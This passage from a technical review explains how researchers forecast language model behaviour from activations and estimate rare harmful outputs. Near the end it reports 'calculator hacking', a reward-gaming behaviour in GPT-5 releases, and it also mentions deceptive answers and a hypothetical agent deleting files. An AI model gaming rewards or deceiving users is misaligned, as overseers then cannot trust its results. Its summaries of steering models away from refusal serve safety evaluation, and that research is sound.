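A correlation of 0.667 would be close to the ceiling in this example, but if the true probabilities varied more, the ceiling would be higher and 0.667 would be further below it. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by splitting the repeated runs into two groups and checking how well the rates in one group match those in the other.

Levy and colleagues also trained several variants of the forecaster.

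| Variant | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecaster | 0.568 | 0.649 |
| Reads the prompt and answer, but not the reasoning | 0.316 | 0.251 |
| Reads only the prompt | 0.348 | 0.279 |
| Starts from random weights instead of OLMo's | 0.477 | 0.504 |
| Keeps OLMo's weights fixed and trains only the prediction network | 0.475 | 0.552 |

The last variant is the closest to an ordinary probe, because it reads OLMo's activations without changing how OLMo computes them. The full forecaster does better with the same text, so the ordinary probe falls short of what is possible. The network that started from random weights had about the same Spearman correlation as the probe-like variant, so reaching that correlation doesn't require anything OLMo had learned. Recognizing the type of question may explain part of that correlation, since some types have more consistent answers than others. Each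 row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little.

The forecaster also transferred poorly to new types of question. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two types and tested it on the third, the Spearman correlations were 0.242 for fact checking, 0.005 for logic and 0.118 for math. Up to about 600 steps of further training on the third type raised them to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193.

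### Predicting the distribution of activations

He and Jiralerspong forecast the average of a model's activations over all the tokens of its answer, a vector of 4,096 numbers that varies from run to run. Their predictors read the activations of Qwen3.5-9B at layer 18 on the prompt, before the first token of the answer. They trained the predictors on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with four runs per prompt at T = 1 and top-p 0.95.

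The best network explained 88% of the variation between prompts in the four-run averages, and a linear map from the last prompt token explained 78%. Even a perfect predictor would score somewhat below 100%, because an average over four runs is noisy.

Two other predictors forecast the full distribution over runs. One uses a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), and the other uses a flow model, which turns random noise into samples from the forecast. The table shows results for new chatbot conversations and for two collections of prompts that were not in the training data: WeirdChat, a catalog of prompts that provoke unexpected behavior, and IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

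| Prompts | Predictor | Energy score | Rank correlation of predicted and observed variance | Predicted variance divided by observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Gaussian | 0.067 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
| Conversations | Flow | 0.067 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| WeirdChat | Gaussian | 0.070 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| WeirdChat | Flow | 0.069 | 0.63 | 1.86 |
| IFEval | Gaussian | 0.103 | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| IFEval | Flow | 0.100 | 0.61 | 1.83 |

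We can't tell from the energy scores how close these forecasts are to perfect unless we know the loss floor, but four runs per prompt are enough to estimate it.

The rank correlations show that the activations on a prompt contain information about how much the answers will vary, as well as about their average. Learning to use this information took a lot of data. With up to 100,000 training prompts, the best Gaussian used the same spread for every prompt, so its rank correlation for variance was near zero. At 200,000 prompts, a version with a separate spread for each prompt did better, and the correlation on conversations rose to 0.815.

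All the forecasts are wider than the observed distributions, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. If a predictor can't locate the center of a distribution exactly, a calibrated forecast has to cover uncertainty about the center as well as the differences between runs. If the Gaussian is calibrated on ordinary conversations, a ratio of 1.53 means that uncertainty about the center adds about half as much variance as sampling does. This interpretation is less certain for WeirdChat and IFEval, because He and Jiralerspong never trained or adjusted the predictors on those prompts.

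As in the study by Zur and colleagues, another model's activations worked nearly as well as the target's own. With 100,000 training prompts, a network that read Qwen2.5-7B's activations explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5's average activations, compared with 86% for one that read Qwen3.5's own. The variance forecasts worked less well when the target was Google's Gemma 4. The Gaussian failed to rank prompts by variance, and the flow model's correlation was only 0.37.

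### The highest possible AUROC

Studies of yes-or-no outcomes usually report the AUROC (called the AUC in earlier sections), which is the chance that a positive run gets a higher score than a negative one, with ties counting as half. Like accuracy, it has a ceiling when the outcomes are random.

Suppose two prompts produce positive runs with probabilities q and q′, and we run each once. The chance that only the first run is positive is q(1 − q′), and the chance that only the second is positive is q′(1 − q). The first chance minus the second is q − q′, so a predictor does best by giving the higher score to the prompt with the higher probability. Its chance of ranking a positive run above a negative one is then the larger of the two products.

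The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. If we draw the prompts independently and π is the overall share of positive runs, the sum of the two products averages 2π(1 − π). This is also the chance that exactly one run is positive. Dividing the average of the larger product by it gives

AUROC ceiling = ½ + (average of |q − q′|) / [4π(1 − π)]

Suppose half the prompts have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The probabilities of two randomly drawn prompts differ by 0.8 half the time and are equal otherwise, so the average difference is 0.4. Since π = 0.5, the denominator is 1 and the ceiling is 0.90. Two runs of the same prompt have identical activations before generation begins, so any predictor that reads those activations must give both runs the same score. Its AUROC within a prompt is therefore exactly 0.5.

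*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example with the same numbers. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. Using each task's failure rate as the predicted chance of failure for all its runs gives an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs, but 0.500 within each task.

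The AUROC ceiling can be very different from the accuracy ceiling.

| Probability of a positive outcome | Accuracy ceiling | AUROC ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half the prompts, 0.1 for half | 90% | 0.90 |
| 0.9 for half the prompts, 0.6 for half | 75% | 0.70 |
| 0.9 for every prompt | 90% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 for half the prompts, 0 for half | 99% | 0.75 |

In the third row, always predicting a positive outcome is right 90% of the time, but nothing distinguishes the runs that will be positive from the others. In the fourth row, the outcome is so rare that always predicting its absence is nearly always right. An AUROC of 0.75 would be the highest possible in the fourth row, but well below the ceiling in the first.

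Using each prompt's observed success rate as the prediction for its runs overestimates the ceiling if the rate is calculated from those same runs. For example, with many prompts, ten runs per prompt and a 50% chance of success on each run, this method gives an AUROC of about 0.68, although the true ceiling is 0.5.

### Labels from greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, each prompt has only one outcome, apart from rounding effects, so every q is 0 or 1 and the AUROC ceiling is 1. If a probe scores lower, either the activations it reads lack some of the relevant information or the probe can't extract it, since sampling adds no randomness.

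Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *No Answer Needed*. They read a model's activations at the last token of a question and predicted whether its answer at temperature zero would be correct, for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average for wrong answers to the average for right ones.

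On trivia questions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across the six models. A classifier that used only an embedding of the question's text, from a separate OpenAI model, did slightly better for five of them. But on questions about cities and birth years, the trivia-trained probe did better than the trivia-trained classifier for all six. So the activations seem to contain information about the model's own knowledge that is useful beyond the training topics. On grade-school math problems, the trivia-trained probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

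Since the answers were greedy, someone with the weights could run the model and check its answer, so even a trivia score of 0.83 leaves a gap of 0.17 that a better predictor could in principle close. The math scores show that a direction learned from trivia doesn't transfer to math, but success in math may still be predictable. The labels don't measure how often sampled answers would be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list the use of a single answer per question as a limitation and suggest generating several to estimate a probability of success.

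*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) read activations slightly later. Qwen3-8B answered 1,500 competition math problems with greedy decoding, and a linear probe predicted whether it would reach the correct answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. The best baseline using text length and next-token entropy reached 0.59 a few tokens later.

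Much of the probe's success could come from recognizing hard problems. Half the problems came from an easy set, of which the model solved 85.1%, and half from a hard set, of which it solved 32.1%. By the formula above, a predictor given only the set each problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy set and 0.72 within the hard set, so it detected more than which set a problem came from.

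The label may also reflect the length limit. David stopped every run at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 runs reached that limit. For those problems, the probe may have predicted whether the model would finish in time rather than whether its reasoning was sound.

### Labels from one sampled run

If each label comes from a single sampled run, a predictor can fall short of a perfect score because of its own errors, the randomness of sampling, or both. Its score is still a lower bound on the ceiling, apart from sampling error.

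In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a reasoning model would call a tool. They collected reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, using the recommended generation settings. For Qwen3, these include a temperature of 0.6, so the model's decisions were presumably sampled. Linear probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token reached an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

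They also trained probes on the activations at the end of the reasoning, and these probes' predictions matched the actual decisions almost perfectly. The predictions made at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning, agreed with these later ones over 80% of the time, so they were right in roughly 80% of cases or more.

The remaining disagreements may have arisen because the early probe missed information about how the model would decide, or because the decision depended on tokens that the sampler had not yet drawn. If two runs of the same prompt nearly always reached the same decision, missed information would explain most of the disagreements.

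Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the activations along the direction that separates tool calls from other responses, which altered the model's decision in up to 79% of cases. As a control, they used a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed. If the control runs were sampled afresh, the decisions must vary very little from run to run, and the ceiling would be close to 100%. But if the experiment used greedy decoding, the result doesn't show how much decisions vary under sampling.

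A high AUROC shows that the probe can detect differences in how likely prompts are to lead to a tool call. It doesn't prove that the model's decision is fixed before it reasons. Some of the differences between prompts are easy to see in the text. In one of the benchmarks, for example, some prompts offer no tool that fits the request, and a predictor that read only the prompt could use this too.

The AUROC fell sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning and then recovered to nearly 1. The information available about a run's outcome can't fall on average as the run unfolds, and the activations at earlier tokens still contain whatever the first probe found. The dip must therefore come from what a linear probe can read at that one token. Esakkiraja and colleagues instead suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty.

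*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) tested probes that made a forecast only when their confidence was high enough. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the prompt and predicted the answer the model would give after writing out an explanation. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, they made a forecast for an average of 37% of questions. Using confident forecasts in place of generated answers on 27 datasets reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points on any dataset.

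A selective predictor can exceed the accuracy ceiling for the whole test by answering only the more predictable prompts. In the earlier example, half the prompts have a certain outcome and half are coin flips, so the ceiling is 75%, but a predictor that answers only the certain half can be right every time. The relevant ceiling for a selective predictor is the one calculated on the prompts it answers.

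### Telling apart two runs of the same prompt

Most pairs of runs in a typical test come from different prompts, so the AUROC mainly measures how well a predictor distinguishes between prompts. In the repeated agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC compared different tasks or different models. An oracle given only each task's difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. Published AUROCs for predictors that monitor the agent as it works are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

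In comparisons limited to runs of the same model on the same task, predictors that watched the early part of a run, including probes on activations, scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Scores improved later in the runs. The low early scores could mean that the predictors missed signs of failure, or that nothing had yet happened to make one run more likely to fail than another.

The test of behavior predictions by He and Jiralerspong has the same structure. They used forecasts of activations to predict whether answers to WeirdChat prompts would show problems such as deception, and gave all four answers to a prompt the same score. They compared these forecasts with a probe that read the actual answers. If the probe did better, part of its advantage would come from information about the prompt that the forecasts missed, and the rest from the random sampling of each answer. Only the first part could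 be recovered before generation.

Once the activations reflect some of the sampled tokens, the AUROC ceiling within a prompt can rise above 0.5, sometimes quickly. The first token of the two-branch agent from the previous section makes A either 95% or 5% likely, so the ceiling rises from 0.5 before that token to 0.95 after it.

Kirin (2026) tested for such information in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. It answered each logic puzzle four times at a temperature of 0.7, and linear probes read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin used only runs that first stated an answer after those tokens.

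In the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Puzzle difficulty explained much of this advantage. In a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, a baseline that combined the token probabilities with simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the required proof, reached 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Adding the activations to the baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for the improvement, from −0.006 to 0.109, included zero.

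Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same puzzle. In 73 such pairs from held-out puzzles in the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Since no predictor could exceed 50% on these pairs before generation, the probe must have detected something that changed during the first 48 tokens.

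A modest change would be enough. Suppose one opening in each pair has a 63% chance of leading to a correct answer and the other has a 37% chance. If exactly one of the two answers is correct, it comes from the better opening with probability 0.63² / (0.63² + 0.37²), or 74%.

The probe's information was also available in the text. A simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. Both may have detected that the model was about to answer early. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect answer came earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others.

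Kirin could not establish the same result in two other tests. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school math problems, and 57% of the logic pairs correctly on a related version of the model. Both intervals included 50%. The openings may have differed little in their chance of success, or the probes may have missed the difference. Sampling new continuations from each opening would distinguish these explanations by estimating the chance of success at the point where the probe reads the activations.

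## What can be forecast well when single runs cannot?

Anyone who knows the 70/30 agent's outcome distribution can closely forecast how often it will pick A over many runs, even though no one can forecast its next pick with more than 70% accuracy. If n runs are independent, the share that end in A has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 runs and 0.46 points for 10,000. A forecast that 69% to 71% of 10,000 runs will end in A is right about 97% of the time.

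Averaging over many runs reduces the sampler's randomness but not the error in a predictor's probability estimate. If a model picks A with probability 70%, a predictor that estimates 65% still reaches the accuracy ceiling on single runs. Over 10,000 runs, though, its estimate implies 6,500 picks of A when the true average is 7,000, an error of about 11 standard deviations.

### Shared prompts and interacting agents

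These figures assume that one run's outcome tells the forecaster nothing new about another's. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share is

q(1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the correlation between runs is ρ, the variance of the observed share approaches q(1 − q)ρ as n grows, instead of zero. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation for 10,000 runs of the 70/30 agent is 4.6 points, the same as for about 100 independent runs, and more runs would barely reduce it.

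Shared prompts are one source of correlation between runs. Suppose a forecaster can't tell the 95% prompts from the 5% prompts in the split collection. If each of 10,000 runs has its own prompt, the share of A has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If 100 prompts have 100 runs each, the standard deviation rises to 4.5 points, because the share now depends mainly on how many of the 100 prompts favor A. For a forecaster who knows every prompt's outcome distribution, it is 0.22 points in both cases.

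Runs can also share text that the sampler has already produced. Suppose an operator samples the two-branch agent's first token once and then starts 10,000 runs from that point. Either about 95% or about 5% of them will end in A, and nobody can know which before the sampler draws the token.

When agents read each other's output, one agent's draws become part of another's prompt. Suppose each agent in a line of 10,000 copies the previous agent's pick with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes its own, choosing A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. Each agent still picks A with probability 70%, but the standard deviation of the share that pick A is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.46 if they picked independently. If they all copy the first agent, the share is as hard to forecast as a single run.

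The underlying rates can change too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations and found that the rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

### Rare behavior and average scores

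Suppose that in 1 run out of 10,000, an agent deletes a file it should have kept. Always forecasting "no deletion" is 99.99% accurate but useless to someone planning a million runs, who should expect about 100 deletions. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation is 10, so the count will probably be between 80 and 120.

Such a behavior is easy to miss in testing. If deletions occur in 1 in 10,000 runs, the chance that 10,000 test runs contain none is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. A test of this size with no deletions rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, so the planner could still face 300 deletions in a million runs.

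Errors this small in absolute terms barely change average scores. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, forecasting 1 in 1,000 adds only about 0.0007 nats per run to the expected log loss, but the planner would prepare for 1,000 deletions instead of 100. Forecasting 71.7% instead of 70% for the 70/30 agent adds about as much to the loss. In an average over many behaviors, a slightly better forecast of a common behavior can outweigh a tenfold error on a rare one.

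A small test can favor the wrong forecast. If the true rate of an output is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 runs will contain no instance of it 37% of the time, and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 will then score better than the correct forecast.

The problem is worse for outcomes without an upper limit, such as the number of files deleted. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, forecasts with very different tails can have almost identical expected scores under any proper scoring rule. For example, mixing a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one changes the tail but barely changes the expected score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens this result and reports no benefit from proper scores even when the aim is only to decide whether a forecast has the right kind of tail.

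For rare yes-or-no behavior, a more useful forecast report gives the expected number of cases in the planned number of runs, with a range, and the ratio of the forecast rate to the observed rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measures errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have an error of 1. It reports the 95th percentile of this error over repeated estimates. It argues against averaging the squared relative error, because an underestimate adds at most 1 while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. A few overestimates can therefore dominate the average, and a limited number of trials may contain none of them.

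On the logarithmic measure, an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper loss that stays finite. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

loss = q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold error gives about the same loss however small the probability is. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and α sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 gives a loss of 2.96 for a tenfold error in either direction, while α = 2 gives 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The best estimator in the experiments depended on how heavily the loss penalized underestimates.

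### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast rare behavior at deployment scale from much smaller tests. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled output shows the behavior, into a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives the expected score of the riskiest prompt in a larger set. The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, and assumes that the scores follow one of the theory's standard patterns.

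Suppose the line gives p = 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 100 prompts and p = 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third in size, from −6 to −4, and it shrinks by a third of its current size with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. When forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output, they extrapolated to as many as 500,000 new prompts. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all of them.

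| Quantity forecast | Test prompts | Average error (orders of magnitude) | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 100–1,000 | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten. If 1.7 is the average error over those same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually close but sometimes fails badly. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

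The probability of at least one harmful output is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that deployment prompt i produces one and the product runs over all deployment prompts. This formula assumes independent draws. Jones and colleagues used the same formula to calculate the true values, so their test could not reveal errors from correlated runs. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, while real users change what they ask.

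In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this as a handcrafted stand-in for the chance of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the absolute error in the probability was also 0.17, so the probabilities must often have been large, which leaves little room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

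Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, raise the further objection that the regular pattern may come from differences among the prompts rather than from randomness in a model's outputs. This doesn't undermine a forecast for a deployment with many different prompts, where those differences matter. But it means the method can't forecast how often an agent will misbehave when it performs the same task a million times.

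### The rate for a single prompt

Estimating a rate by counting cases in ordinary runs takes many runs when the cases are rare. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 cases, which takes a million runs if the rate is 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues calculate that a rate of 1 in a billion would require about 10¹¹ runs.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing runs from an altered model that misbehaves more often. If P(r) is the probability of run r under the original model and P′(r) its probability under the altered one, the estimated rate is the average of

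[P(r) / P′(r)] × (1 if r shows the behavior, 0 if not)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful text, that text counts as 1/1,000 of a case. The estimate is correct on average, provided the altered model can produce every harmful text that the original can.

Angell and colleagues created the altered model by adding a vector to the activations to make refusals less likely. They estimated rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. However, their reference values came from 10,000 ordinary runs per prompt, so a reference rate of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single occurrence.

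Their ordinary runs also show that one greedy answer reveals little about rare behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Rewording a request often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. The estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. An accurate rate for one wording can be a poor forecast for users who ask the same thing differently. Angell and colleagues could use a test set of paraphrases to predict the highest rates among new prompts. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the "new" prompts reworded requests already in the test set.

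Yang and colleagues estimated rates as low as 1 in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the behavior while limiting how far its probabilities moved from the original's. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 runs of the trained copy gave a 95th-percentile error of about a factor of 15. Most of the events were appearances of a particular token in at most 50 tokens of text. Accurate reference rates were possible for these events because the original model's next-token probabilities give the chance of the token even in runs where it never appears. They don't directly give the chance that an agent will take a harmful action, and the training also needs a signal that guides the copy toward the behavior.

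An altered model may also produce some forms of a behavior often and others almost never. The estimate is then usually too low, but occasionally far too high because one of the rare forms appears and gets a huge weight. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods avoid this problem in *PosteriorBench*. They sampled a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to collect genuine examples of behaviors with rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Special instructions and added activation vectors took little computation but produced unrepresentative examples, and more computation hardly helped. Fine-tuning on genuine examples worked better, but only after about a million model calls, many of which were needed to find the examples. No method produced representative examples efficiently, even though the behaviors were simple enough to detect with a text search.

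Pernice and Aranguri avoid the weights. They blend the scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate a straight-line trend to the original model. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to separate requests that the model never answered in 100,000 runs from those it answered at least once. The test measured how well the method ranked the requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. The trend is an empirical pattern, and they acknowledge that it may not hold elsewhere.

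Activations can also help direct the sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use them to group unfinished outputs and give rare groups more continuations. The estimate is correct on average even if the groups are uninformative, but the best version in their main comparison was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

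### Forecasts for a real deployment

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of model misbehavior with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used another model to count misbehavior. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production data used to check them.

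Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts had no better average log loss than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates did.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the production system, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.
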